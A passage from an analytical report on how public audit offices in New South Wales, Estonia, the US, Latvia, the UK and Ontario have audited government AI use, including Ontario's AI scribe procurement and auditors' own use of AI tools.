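The auditors then looked at 15 projects and found that agencies had applied the framework to 13 of them. The other two were older than the framework, but current guidance requires agencies to apply it throughout a system's life, so the auditors expected agencies to apply it to those two as well. Four of the 15 projects had no cyber risk assessment. According to the Audit Office of NSW, these gaps reduce confidence that agencies have properly assessed whether their tools are reliable, secure and appropriate. The auditors did not report that any of the four projects was insecure. Because they selected the agencies for their heavy or promising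 use of AI, the results can't be used to estimate how common these gaps are across the state.

One good example is a Transport for New South Wales project that has used a private company's AI since July 2024 to find drivers who are not wearing a seatbelt properly. The software scans photographs from more than 100 million trips and passes on those that seem to show an offence. At least three people review each one before anyone receives a fine, and drivers can ask for a review or go to court. Researchers at Monash University estimated in advance that the programme would prevent 17 to 26 deaths and 41 to 62 serious injuries over five years. Early data suggest that more people are wearing their seatbelts correctly.

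Three reviews should prevent most wrongful fines. If each reviewer missed one in ten of the software's mistakes, and they judged independently, only one mistake in a thousand would get past all three. In practice, they see the same photograph and know the software has flagged it, so they will sometimes make the same error. Offences that the software misses are harder to study. To protect privacy, the system promptly and permanently deletes photographs that do not indicate an offence, so an auditor cannot later count the offences it missed. The department could estimate the number by having people check a small random sample of these photographs before deletion.

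A year earlier, the same audit office had recommended that agencies create a central AI inventory and adopt an AI policy. IDM's *IT Governance Lacking in NSW Public Sector* reports that fewer than half of the agencies examined then had a formal policy, and a quarter had a strategy for getting the most out of AI. In 2026, half of the ten agencies had a policy and half had a strategy. This may be an improvement, but the ten were chosen as leading users of AI and would probably have done better than average in 2025 too.

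The Australian federal parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit also held an inquiry into how public bodies use and govern AI, according to *The growth of AI use amongst government agencies* (Haddon, 2026).

### Government lists in Estonia and the United States

Several other European SAIs have examined AI in their own governments. EUROSAI's joint volume reprints reports from all three Baltic countries, including a Lithuanian one on how the public sector manages AI. Norway's SAI presented a performance audit of AI in central government to the group in December 2024, when participants were sharing their first findings.

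Estonia had an official list of AI solutions long before most countries, but its National Audit Office found that nobody had updated it for two to three years. The list contained more than 130 solutions from 53 public organisations, including one-off projects and tools no longer in use. In their own survey, the auditors found that only 20 organisations had developed AI and fewer than 30 solutions were in active use. The list and the survey do not cover exactly the same organisations, but the list still greatly overstated how much AI the Estonian state was using.

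The auditors wanted an up-to-date list mainly so that organisations could learn from one another and avoid paying twice for the same thing. The state has built some tools for shared use, such as Bürokratt, a chatbot that has cost more than 6 million euros and serves ten organisations. Other systems on the auditors' list affect people more directly. The unemployment insurance fund, for instance, uses a tool that predicts how likely a client is to find work within six months.

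Some specialists whom the Estonian auditors interviewed doubted that everything on the list was AI, because several of the tools could not learn. The definition matters for accountability because a government that lists only systems that learn will leave out those that follow fixed rules, which can also harm people if the rules are bad. The Dutch framework avoids this problem by covering algorithms of any kind.

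The United States has had similar trouble with its lists of AI uses, although federal law requires agencies to publish them every year. GAO reviewed 20 agencies' inventories for an early round of reporting and found that only five gave comprehensive information on every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors. Some left out required details, such as whether a system was in development or in operation. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

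Eleven agencies that GAO examined in 2025 reported 571 AI uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Some of that growth may come from better reporting, so actual use may have grown less. A single reported use can also be either a small experiment or a tool for an entire workforce.

The Small Business Administration, which supports small companies with loans and advice, published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024. It released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. In a report that May, GAO criticised the omission as a clear breach of the agency's duty to report. The omission may have done little harm, because the inventory had only seven entries, which officials described as far from full implementation.

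Even a complete list would not show that the systems work or that an agency has people who understand them. The IRS, the American tax service, listed 126 active AI uses in its inventory in June 2025. In March 2026, GAO called on it to close gaps in staff skills, improve the quality of its information and manage AI more strategically.

### Savings that public bodies report themselves

Latvia's State Audit Office asked public institutions what they used AI for and what they had gained from it. According to the Latvian news site bb.lv, 83 institutions took part in the 2025 survey. Of these, 17 per cent actively used AI, and another 22 per cent planned to introduce it soon. Typical uses were translation, information searches, data analysis and virtual assistants for the public.

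Of the Latvian institutions already using AI, 41 per cent, or roughly 6 out of 14, had recorded higher productivity. That is too few institutions to show much about what AI does for the state. The auditors also found no clear mechanism for tracking what the government invests in AI and what it gets in return, though it expects to spend considerably more in the coming years. They said that without one, nobody will be able to tell whether institutions have become more efficient.

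The bb.lv article also quotes the head of the audit office, Edgars Korčagins, as saying that AI had developed where institutions happened to have specialists, money and interested management. He did not think this was necessarily bad, but it meant that AI did not always develop where the state needed it most.

Costs are hard to follow elsewhere too. Fewer than half of the countries in the EUROSAI audit reported a clearly defined AI budget. In New South Wales, most of the ten agencies did not track their AI costs centrally, and the auditors warned that the bills are becoming less predictable. Suppliers increasingly charge by the amount of text a model processes, not the number of users. If claimants upload ten pages of documents instead of five, an agency's bill could roughly double even though it decides the same number of claims.

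The United Kingdom's SAI, the National Audit Office, also began with a survey. It covered 89 bodies, including the main departments, according to Government Transformation's *NAO*. The National Audit Office's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI* reports that AI was not yet widely used, but that 70 per cent of the surveyed bodies were piloting or planning it. The office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) criticises the government because its 2021 national strategy had no coherent plan for AI in the public sector.

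By October 2026 the National Audit Office was publishing examples of AI in daily use. Its *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities* presents Justice Transcribe as a practical example for other organisations. The Ministry of Justice and the prison and probation service developed the tool to record probation officers' meetings, and they estimate that it will save 450,000 hours a year. Staff reported better notes and better conversations because they no longer have to write while someone is talking to them.

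At 1,600 working hours a year, the estimated saving equals about 280 full-time jobs. Any benefit to taxpayers or people on probation depends on how officers use that time. In May the National Audit Office had published its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) for the committees that oversee risk in public bodies. The guide advises them not to assume that individual productivity gains will turn into savings for the whole organisation, according to Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*. A transcript can also contain mistakes that matter a great deal to the person it describes, which a count of hours saved will not show.

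The Department for Work and Pensions has a model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, the department estimates that this prevents an additional 715 cases a month from falling into arrears and saves the work of 49 full-time employees. To know how many arrears cases the model prevented, the department has to know what would have happened without it. The most convincing way to find out is to handle a random group of similar cases the old way and compare the results. A simple before-and-after comparison could credit the model with an improvement caused by something else, such as a stronger job market.

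Good examples help public bodies that do not know where to start, and Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) is open about whose estimates it is quoting. But ministers may cite an example as if it were an audit. In *The NAO's AI Strategy*, published in August 2026, the office promises independent assurance of how public bodies use AI. If it later audits a project it has praised, it will have to be ready to report findings that contradict that praise.

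### Responsibility on paper

Governments have been quick to appoint people to be responsible for AI. All the countries in the EUROSAI audit reported a body in charge of oversight, but only about half had published guidelines for it to apply. The Audit Office of NSW found the same pattern within agencies:

| Part of governance | Agencies that had considered AI in it |
|---|---|
| Accountability for AI systems | 10 of 10 |
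| Staff training | 8 of 10 |
| Regular reports to senior management | 7 of 10 |
| Risk management | 5 of 10 |
| IT policies, including tests for bias and vulnerabilities | 4 of 10 |
| Procurement | 1 of 10 |

An official responsible for a system can do little if the agency never asked the supplier for test results or notice of changes. The low figure for procurement is therefore the most worrying in the table, although the state's agencies are not required to follow the relevant national framework. GAO, the American SAI, also addresses purchasing in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which recommends that agencies collect the lessons they learn from buying AI and use them in later purchases.

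Outsourcing can also obscure whether agencies' security requirements are being met. Under the New South Wales cyber security policy, which covers all IT, an agency does not have to report whether it meets a requirement that another organisation handles for it. It can answer that a third party manages the matter. In the part of the policy on protecting systems and data, 33 per cent of agencies complied in 2024–25 and a further 22 per cent gave this answer. Some of those suppliers may have excellent security, and the agencies may know that, but the state body that collects the reports does not. The auditors noted that agencies remain accountable for services they have outsourced.

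In Latvia, Korčagins asked what happens if an AI system makes a wrong decision on a permit, or if a person follows a virtual assistant's mistaken advice. In his view, the public administration should take responsibility for the solutions it offers, and the law needs to be clearer about this. His answer matches INTOSAI's principle that the government stays responsible for its actions. Holding the administration responsible would also help the claimant in the invented case, who has no contract with the software company and could hardly pursue it herself.

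### The findings compared

| Audit | Question | Method | Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2024 | Which AI do government bodies use, and do they know its risks and results? | Investigation of 70 organisations, based on what they reported | 433 systems; results unknown for 35% of those in use | Nobody can show whether many of the systems work |
| Netherlands, 2026 | Do the police control the risks of iTrechter? | Review of profiles and safeguards | No privacy impact assessment, no measures against indirect discrimination | Safeguards are missing; discrimination is neither shown nor ruled out |
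| New South Wales, 2026 | Do agencies keep track of their AI and assess it? | Review of 10 agencies and 15 projects | 4 partial registers; 4 projects without a cyber risk assessment | Agencies cannot fully show that their AI is reliable and secure |
| Estonia, 2025 | How much AI does the public sector use, and what holds it back? | Survey, 48 replies from 58 organisations | Official list 2–3 years out of date | The state has no reliable overview |
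| Latvia, 2025 | How do institutions use AI? | Survey of 83 institutions | 17% use AI; no clear way to track spending and results | The state cannot show what it gains from AI |
| United States, first inventories | Are agencies' AI lists complete and accurate? | Review of 20 inventories | 15 incomplete or inaccurate | The lists are faulty |
| United States, 2026 | Did the Small Business Administration publish its AI uses? | Check against reporting duties | No inventory from 2021 to 2024 | The agency broke a reporting duty |
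| United Kingdom, 2024 | How far has government adopted AI, and does it have a plan? | Survey of 89 bodies | 70% piloting or planning AI; no coherent plan in 2021 | Planning was weak |

None of these findings establishes that a particular AI system gives wrong results. That is only mildly reassuring, because the auditors were mostly checking other things, such as whether lists of systems were complete. They would have had to recheck decisions to find wrong ones.

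The surveys are also weaker evidence than the file reviews, because an organisation filling in a questionnaire can forget a system or describe a mediocre one generously, and the auditors may never notice. In New South Wales, the auditors asked what agencies had done for particular projects and could see when an assessment was missing. But they covered only 15 projects, while the Dutch court got a rough picture of 433 systems. A survey is a sensible start for a government with no overview of its AI systems. Later auditors can use the Dutch investigation to choose which systems to test, and the 35 per cent with unknown results would be good candidates.

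### How governments responded

Governments have mostly accepted the criticism and pointed to work already under way. In Estonia, the responsible ministry was updating its list of AI solutions while the auditors were preparing their report. The Dutch police plan to replace iTrechter with a modern application, which could solve the security problem, but they would still have to explain why they need someone's personal data for a profile.

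New South Wales introduced a new AI policy in July 2026, after the period the auditors had examined. The state's Office of AI told them it would improve some of the matters they had raised. The auditors still recommended that agencies assess all the AI covered by the framework by 30 June 2027, and the audit office plans a separate performance audit of AI. Agencies in the state often leave weaknesses unfixed after auditors report them. In 2025–26, 42 per cent of the auditors' findings on internal controls, most of which were unrelated to AI, repeated earlier findings, up from 33 per cent the year before.

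## Ontario's audit of AI bought from suppliers

Unlike most of their colleagues elsewhere, auditors in the Canadian province of Ontario had results from tests of the software. The province's purchasing agency had tested one kind of AI product before approving it and had kept the evaluators' comments. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, a special report published on 12 May 2026, therefore shows in unusual detail how suppliers' claims can get through public purchasing unchecked.

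Auditor General Shelley Spence examined whether the ministry in charge of AI and procurement had effective ways to plan for AI, choose secure tools and prepare its staff. Between January and November 2025, her office interviewed officials, compared the province's AI strategy with those of other governments, and checked a selection of AI projects against Ontario's rules. To examine the purchases, it read the request for bids, the bids and the evaluators' assessments. The auditors sought reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels of assurance. They did not run any of the products, so their findings on errors rest on what the evaluators wrote.

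### From request for bids to approval

An AI scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the clinical note. Ontario's health ministry started a programme to spread these tools and pays part of the cost. Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, designed the request for bids after consulting the ministry, the provincial agency Ontario Health and OntarioMD, a company that helps doctors adopt technology. The resulting list of approved suppliers took effect in April 2025. Doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists can buy from suppliers on the list or from other companies.

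In the first stage, suppliers declared that their products met requirements such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Suppliers that did so went on to a second stage, in which evaluators could award up to 530 points.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved suppliers | Average as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 86% |
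| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 | 69% |
| Security controls | 63 | 45 | 71% |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 | 89% |
| Note formats, languages, several speakers | 47 | 43 | 91% |
| Ease of use, training, price | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Accuracy of the medical notes | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Independent report on security controls | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 | 60% |
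| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 | 30% |

A supplier needed 371 points, or 70 per cent, to pass, and no criterion had its own minimum. A company could therefore score zero for accuracy, bias and every part of security and still reach 407. A company with perfect software and complete documents but no presence in Ontario could reach 371 at most, so it would have failed if it lost one more point.

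Under this scoring, a supplier could make up for bad medical notes by having an office in Toronto, even though the office is no evidence that the notes are correct. A province may still reasonably want to support local firms, and a nearby supplier may be easier to hold to its promises.

The auditors also criticised the low weights for security and bias. Supply Ontario has a better defence here, because privacy and security together, counting all their parts, were worth 223 points, or 42 per cent of the total. But the requirements for earning these points were weak. For the points on bias, for instance, suppliers described their procedures and did not have to provide any test results.

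### The tests on simulated patients

Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated appointments. The bidders ran them through their software and sent back the resulting notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

All 20 products that later won approval made mistakes. Twelve produced notes that named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made things up, including a referral to therapy and an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Evaluators also found the statement "no masses found" in notes although the recordings contained no such discussion, so another doctor reading them later might think that somebody had looked for a tumour.

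Omissions were the most common fault. Seventeen products left out key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both. The auditors counted only those six as incomplete in their summary chart, which is why some accounts of the audit put the omission rate at 30 per cent instead of 85.

These are counts of products, so they do not mean that 60 per cent of notes contain the wrong drug. Two recordings are too few to estimate how often a product makes mistakes in ordinary use. Every supplier worked from the same recordings, so one hard-to-hear drug name might account for most of the 12 errors.

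The results could also be too favourable, because the suppliers produced their notes without the evaluators watching. The suppliers signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could still have run each recording several times and submitted the best note. A live demonstration would have prevented this.

The evaluators found and recorded the errors. The suppliers lost a few points out of 530 for them, and Supply Ontario approved all 20 suppliers.

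### Documents that never arrived

Bidders also had to send evidence about security and privacy. Eleven of the 20 approved suppliers sent no third-party audit report or security certification. Five sent neither a threat risk assessment, which looks for ways an attacker could get into a system, nor a privacy impact assessment. The two groups may overlap, so between 11 and 16 suppliers had at least one of these gaps.

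In their summary, the auditors treat these documents as compulsory, but according to the detailed findings, a bidder could instead say when it would provide them. Some of the suppliers may therefore have followed the rules. All 20 declared that they had the necessary documents.

When a supplier did send an outside assessor's report, the evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and whether the assessor had noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks of AI. Suppliers did not have to provide evidence for their promise that patients' data would stay in Canada.

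Approval made these claims look more reliable than they were. Doctors heard that approved scribes met "provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage", according to Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, who wrote the article, are family doctors who use AI scribes and study health technology. They think the reliance on suppliers' own accounts is a more important finding than the made-up text in the notes. Their view is reasonable, because a doctor who was in the room can recognise an error in a note but cannot see how a company stores the recording.

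Supply Ontario's public list of approved products, *Tender-20123*, also includes profiles written like advertisements. One calls its product "one of the most accurate AI scribes available" but gives no test result.

The website for ADGScribe, another product on the list, featured praise from two doctors. Giancola and Vescera report in *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news* that neither name belongs to anyone registered to practise in Canada, and that the doctors' photographs appear elsewhere online under other names. The company did not answer their questions. Most Canadian registers of doctors are open to the public, so anyone vetting the company could have looked up the two names. Fake testimonials would not prove that the software is bad, and the auditors did not name individual suppliers.

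### The identity check

The supplier's own report identified a weakness in the province's facial-recognition system, but the ministry did not act on it. The system, called the Document Verification Service and supplied by Interac, is meant to let people register for government services online. Users take a live video of themselves smiling or moving their face, and the software matches the face and checks that it belongs to a real person. The province expects to use it later for services such as social assistance and health programmes.

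A test report from November 2022 covered 214 people and called the group "too small" and not diverse enough to represent Canada's population. A second report, from February 2023, on whether the software can detect fakes, covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. By the calculation used earlier for a hypothetical identity check, even 214 tests without an error could not rule out an overall error rate of 1.4 per cent, or a rate of about 24 per cent for a group with 11 people in the sample.

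Ontario's AI Directive requires ministries to choose products that suppliers have trained and tested on representative data. The ministry did not challenge the two reports. At the time of the audit, the project had no plan for more representative tests or for monitoring bias after the launch. The product was also proprietary, and the ministry had little insight into how it produced decisions.

The auditors warned that the software might reject some groups more often than others, and that nobody had the evidence to tell whether it did.

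The ministry accepted the criticism and says it has since introduced the service in phases, tested it on diverse users, and let people use other channels, such as visiting an office. The other channels are especially useful because they help people the software wrongly rejects, even if the tests miss the fault. The ministry also says it relies less on suppliers' tests because it restricts AI systems to approved data sources. That could help with a chatbot, but it is hard to see how it would make face matching fairer. The auditors have not yet verified any of the ministry's claims.

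### AI outside any contract

Public servants also used AI that the province had not bought. Between April and August 2025, 12,000 of them visited about 400 AI websites from government devices, and a Microsoft security tool rated 244 of those sites unsafe. Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI site the government had approved, accounted for 6 per cent of use. Only 3 per cent of the 55,000 staff had completed the training on responsible use.

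A list of contracts would not reveal the ministry's dependence on free AI websites. If staff use one to draft letters or summarise files, the ministry has no right to its logs, gets no notice of changes, and cannot tell which work would suffer if the site closed. The ministry could see which sites staff visited but not what they uploaded, so the auditors could report a risk of leaks but not how much information, if any, had leaked.

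In one documented hospital leak in September 2024, a former employee's unapproved transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. A list of properly checked products might help prevent such leaks, which is the best argument for the province's scribe programme despite its faults.

The auditors want the ministry to block unsafe sites, move staff to Copilot Chat and let them use it only in Microsoft's browsers, because its data protection can fail in others. These steps make sense for security, but they would also make the whole public service more dependent on one company, and the auditors did not ask for an exit plan.

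### What the government accepted

The ministry agreed with all five recommendations addressed to it. Supply Ontario agreed with four of its five and half of the fifth, but some of its promises are cautious.

| Recommendation | Reply |
|---|---|
| Block unsafe AI websites | Agreed; the ministry says it has blocked high-risk sites |
| Give security, privacy, bias and accuracy more weight | Rejected; Supply Ontario considers the weights appropriate |
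| Set minimum scores for these criteria | Agreed for future AI purchases |
| Make doctors confirm in the software that they have reviewed a note | Agreed; Supply Ontario will explore with suppliers whether this is feasible |
| Obtain independent security reports every year | Agreed; all current scribe contracts now include this |
| Require results of bias tests | Agreed for future AI purchases |
| Require live demonstrations | Agreed; Supply Ontario will "consider" them |

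The rejected recommendation may matter less than it seems, because a minimum score for accuracy would stop a supplier from making up for bad notes with a strong local presence, however few points accuracy is worth. That depends largely on how high Supply Ontario sets the minimum. In its reply, Supply Ontario gives security and privacy as the purpose of the new thresholds and does not mention accuracy.

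Live demonstrations are possible. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded non-profit, ran a national programme that offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a one-year licence for an AI scribe. *Scaling Up* (2026), the C.D. Howe Institute's account of a meeting at which Spence spoke, reports that an outside advisory group set the programme's requirements and took part in product tests and live demonstrations.

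Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, was less receptive than his officials. According to CJME, he said the errors had arisen only while the province was reviewing the products, and that doctors were not using those products in practice. The errors did come from tests, not patients' records. But Supply Ontario had approved the products a year earlier, and a spokesperson for the health minister told Giancola and Vescera that roughly 5,000 Ontario physicians were using an AI scribe. Crawford also maintained that Copilot was the product public servants used. The ministry now counts about 23,000 monthly users, but this figure is not comparable with the 6 per cent, since someone who opens Copilot once a month may use another chatbot every day.

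Crawford told reporters that AI scribes save doctors five to seven hours a week, though CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* gives his figure as around five. Clinicians in the national programme reported saving much less, about 1.1 hours a week during working hours and nearly another hour after work, according to Canada Health Infoway (2026). Even so, about 90 per cent of them called the tool valuable to their practice.

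### Whether a doctor's review can replace testing

The main defence of the purchase is that a doctor reads every note. In *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the health consultant Will Falk says every serious deployment assumes such a review. He adds that everyone in the industry knew AI scribes from 2024 made things up, and that newer products are better.

Officials describe manual review as a requirement, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. But the auditors found that although OntarioMD's guidelines told doctors to review the notes, doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had. A confirmation button would create a record of the review, though a doctor in a hurry could click it without reading the notes.

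A doctor's review probably catches some types of error better than others. A doctor who has just prescribed one drug has a good chance of noticing a different one in the note, if she reads that line. An invented blood test should also look odd to her. Omissions, the most common fault in Ontario's tests, are harder to catch because she has to remember something that is not on the page, perhaps after seeing 15 more patients.

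Neither Crawford nor Falk cited a measurement of how many errors doctors catch. Participants in the C.D. Howe meeting agreed that human review is a necessary safeguard, but that was their opinion, and many represented companies in the health sector. The national programme results they heard about covered workload, time and satisfaction, not errors left in the notes. The health ministry knows of no harm to patients, which is mildly reassuring, but a detail missing from a record may do harm years later without anyone tracing it to the software.

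Researchers could measure this with planted errors, as in the test of officials who review an identity check, using draft notes from simulated appointments.

Until somebody does so, a rough calculation can indicate what is at stake. Clinicians in the national programme use scribes for about 1.2 million appointments a month. If 2 per cent of the drafts contained a serious error and doctors caught nine out of ten of these errors, 2,400 would still enter patients' records each month. If the buyer had chosen products that make half as many errors, only 1,200 would, with no extra work for doctors.

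Careful review also uses up the time that scribes save. If all 10,000 licences are in use, each clinician records about 28 appointments a week, so saving two hours a week amounts to a little over four minutes per appointment. Checking each note for four more minutes would use up nearly all of that. Roughly a fifth of the clinicians who saved time used it to see or take on more patients, which leaves them with more notes to check.

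A doctor cannot detect some faults by reading the software's notes, however carefully. The notes don't show whether the supplier encrypts recordings or where it stores them. If the software makes more mistakes with certain accents, she may see two or three bad notes and blame the microphone. A test with many speakers would reveal the pattern.

So a busy professional's review cannot replace testing before purchase. The review is still needed, because no test covers every conversation and suppliers keep updating their products. Falk's point about newer products is fair, but it is a reason to test them again rather than rely on doctors alone.

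Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026), in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, argue that clinical review does not guarantee accuracy and advise patients to refuse the scribes. The health ministry says doctors need a patient's consent before using one. But refusing may be hard. A participant in the C.D. Howe meeting described a physician who declined to see a patient who had asked not to have a scribe.

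### Developments since May 2026

Supply Ontario has written an annual security report into current contracts, which is the clearest change for products already in use. Most of its other promises apply to future purchases, as do several of the auditors' recommendations. In its replies, Supply Ontario did not promise to retest the 20 products whose notes contained errors, and the auditors did not ask it to. The public list has since grown to at least 25 products, and in June it still included ADGScribe. France Gélinas, the opposition's health critic, wants the province to restart the process and make every supplier apply again.

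In June, OntarioMD (2026) launched online privacy and security training that covers AI tools, but did not present it as a response to the audit. The government says it has acted on some of the recommendations. The auditors normally follow up after two years and again after five, so their first check of that claim is due around 2028. By then, suppliers will probably have replaced most of the models behind today's AI scribes.

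An individual doctor can give up an AI scribe fairly easily, by choosing another one or going back to typing notes. Supply Ontario's next big health project, a single electronic medical record system for primary care across the province, will not be as easy to give up. Raza and Spithoff want the agency to apply the lessons of the scribe purchase before it asks for bids.

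## How audit offices use AI themselves

Public auditors also buy AI, sometimes from the same companies as the ministries they examine. An auditor may criticise a purchasing agency for accepting suppliers' claims, and draft that criticism with a tool that the audit office accepted on the basis of similar claims. A bad tool does little direct harm in an audit office, which does not pay benefits or treat patients. But parliament relies on audit reports to learn what has gone wrong elsewhere, so a fault that the auditors' tool misses may stay hidden for years.

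### Finding, reading and drafting

Auditors use AI mainly to pick out suspicious transactions, read long documents and draft text. Du's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* reports that several audit offices described their tools at INTOSAI's congress in Egypt in October 2025. Britain's National Audit Office uses machine learning to assess fraud risk, an off-the-shelf product for routine tests, and generative AI to help review board minutes. India's auditors look for signs of collusion in public tenders, such as repeated cancellations or rival bidders who share an internet address.

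The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy Framework* (2025) of India's SAI, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), describes some early projects. In one, auditors trained a model on electronic transport documents to find circular trading, in which companies invoice one another in a ring without delivering goods. Another concerned a digital literacy programme whose training centres had to upload a photograph of each trainee. Auditors used a model to look for centres that had claimed training costs more than once with the same picture, and for pictures that did not show a person.

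How easily auditors can catch an AI tool's mistake depends on the task. If a tool misreads a date in a contract, an auditor can find the mistake by opening the contract. If a drafting tool adds an unsupported claim, an editor can find it by checking the draft against the audit file. Mistakes are much harder to notice when a tool selects which transactions to examine, because nobody looks at the ones it leaves out.

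### Whole populations and shorter audits

Auditors have traditionally sampled files because they could not read them all. A tool that can go through every file may find many more of the people harmed by a faulty decision.

Suppose the auditors of the invented benefits agency run a tool over all 40,000 claims, 1,600 of which were decided wrongly. The tool flags 90 per cent of the wrong decisions and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the correct ones. The auditors get a list of 2,208 claims, check each one by hand, and can name 1,440 people who received a wrong decision. A random sample of 300 claims would have found about 12 wrong decisions.

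The tool has still missed 160 wrong decisions among the 37,792 claims it did not flag. The auditors don't know this number, but they can estimate it by checking 300 of those claims at random. They would most likely find one error, which would give a 95 per cent upper bound of nearly 600 missed errors. They could then report that at least 1,440 decisions were wrong, and probably no more than about 2,030. The ordinary sample would have given a range of roughly 800 to 2,800.

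This is much better evidence, but the auditors had to check about 2,500 files by hand instead of 300. An office that mainly wants faster audits has to give up some of the improvement in evidence, for instance by checking only part of the list.

Audit offices report or expect large time savings from AI. According to Du, a pilot in Kenya reviews the financial statements of more than 9,000 public entities, and tasks that used to take between 30 minutes and several days now take three to five seconds. Saving half an hour on each entity's statements would free about 4,500 hours. India's auditor general, K. Sanjay Murthy, says that analysing data before fieldwork has shortened the audit cycle (Hindustan Times, *CAG develops AI tools for audits, projects ready for pan-India launch*). The head of Bulgaria's audit office expects a new AI assistant to halve the time needed to check a public purchase,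 which now takes from two days to more than a week.

These are the offices' own claims, and the Bulgarian one is a forecast. The Kenyan figure, given in seconds, covers only the machine's part of the work, and someone still has to review what it finds. Auditors who ask ministries to show how they measured their savings from AI should expect the same question. But auditors do spend time copying figures from one document to another, and even a modest saving could free enough time for a few more audits a year.

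Most audit offices seem convinced that AI can help them. In a survey of more than 60 SAIs that Egypt's audit office presented at the congress, 92 per cent thought AI could improve audit results and 90 per cent were planning to use it in their audits. These figures don't measure whether AI has improved audits so far.

### When an AI output counts as audit evidence

AI output used as audit evidence must be sufficient and appropriate, like any other audit evidence. Two regulators of private auditors have explained what this involves. India's National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA) oversees the auditors of listed and other large companies. Its *General Principles for Technology Adoption in Audit* (2026) allows auditors to treat a tool's output as evidence only after they have understood where it comes from, assessed the risk of error or manipulation, and tested it accordingly. The *Generative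 and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the United Kingdom's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which has a similar role, covers the same problem at greater length. Neither document applies to SAIs, but SAIs face the same questions.

Auditors often need a tool's output only to locate the evidence. If a tool points to a penalty clause in a contract, the auditor reads the clause and cites the contract. In the benefits example, the evidence for each of the 1,440 wrong decisions is the claimant's payslips. Auditors can therefore get good results from a fairly unreliable tool, as long as they don't draw conclusions from what it did not flag.

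Sometimes a model's output is the best evidence auditors have. In the Indian state of Odisha, auditors wanted to check whether the forest department had planted the trees it had paid for, but they could not reach some of the sites. Models estimated the height, number and species of the trees from images. To use such estimates as evidence, auditors could compare the model's results with their own measurements at sites they can reach. A close match would support the estimates for the remote sites only if those sites are similar. The CAG of India calls for this kind of validation, including tests on historical data and checks of how much the results change under different conditions.

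An office that buys a language model has less information about it. According to the FRC, an audit firm usually cannot obtain the training data and may get no detailed information about the model's internal logic. The regulator does not consider this a reason to reject the model, but says the firm may need to test it more. The tests can cover a wide variety of cases, both ordinary and unusual, because it is hard to predict where an opaque tool will perform badly.

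The FRC accepts a higher risk of faulty outputs if the audit as a whole becomes more likely to reach the right conclusion. This is sensible, because the tool in the benefits example misses 160 of the 1,600 errors, while a sample of 300 would miss almost all of them. The FRC also warns that testing a whole population may give less conclusive evidence about each item than traditional work on a sample. Auditors who write that they "examined all transactions" should therefore explain that a model examined them, and how closely.

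In one of the FRC's worked examples, a fictional firm uses a language model to summarise a company's board minutes. The software first divides the minutes into numbered passages so that each statement in the summary can cite its source. It then summarises each meeting separately, looks for themes across the year, and combines the two. The citations make invented statements in the summary easier to catch, but they don't show what it left out, and the firm still requires an auditor to read the minutes. The tool helps the auditor decide where to look closely, but it saves less time than its speed suggests.

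The CAG of India expects some audited bodies to contest findings that rest on a model, either by challenging the model's reliability or by presenting an AI analysis of their own. To defend such findings, an audit office needs the same kind of records that it demands from ministries. NFRA wants auditors to keep the tool's version and settings, and a record that would let an experienced outsider understand what the tool did. If the supplier has retired the model by the time a minister objects, the office can no longer repeat the analysis. It can still defend the finding if it has kept the source documents, such as payslips, and its own calculations.

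### The Sharm El-Sheikh Declaration

INTOSAI's members set out a common position at the end of the 2025 congress. INTOSAI's *Sharm El-Sheikh Declaration* (2025) describes AI as a pivotal tool for making audits more efficient and accurate, provided that its use is reliable, responsible and ethical. The members confirmed five points:

1. Auditors need a "hybrid model" that combines the efficiency of AI with their own expertise.
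2. Their use of AI must be ethical.
3. Responsible and safe use of data and technology depends on effective governance.
4. SAIs need to build their skills, in ways that suit their different circumstances, and cooperate internationally.
5. It is important to audit governments' use of AI.

The declaration also calls for SAIs to manage the risks of AI, "especially those related to algorithmic bias, data security and data protection". It does not mention dependence on suppliers, so it is not a warning about AI that governments cannot do without. The fifth point is one line long and does not specify what such audits should cover.

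This omission is only weak evidence that SAIs consider dependence unimportant. AI was one of the congress's two technical themes, the discussion was mainly about auditors' own use of it, and a text that every member can accept will leave out a good deal. According to Du, delegates did discuss AI models that are hard to interpret, along with old computer systems, high initial costs and skills gaps.

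INTOSAI's members agreed in a declaration that the organisation's bodies should work together so that its professional standards keep up with the technology. The declaration has no rules on how an SAI should test a commercial product before using it in an audit, so for now each office decides for itself.

### Buying tools and building them

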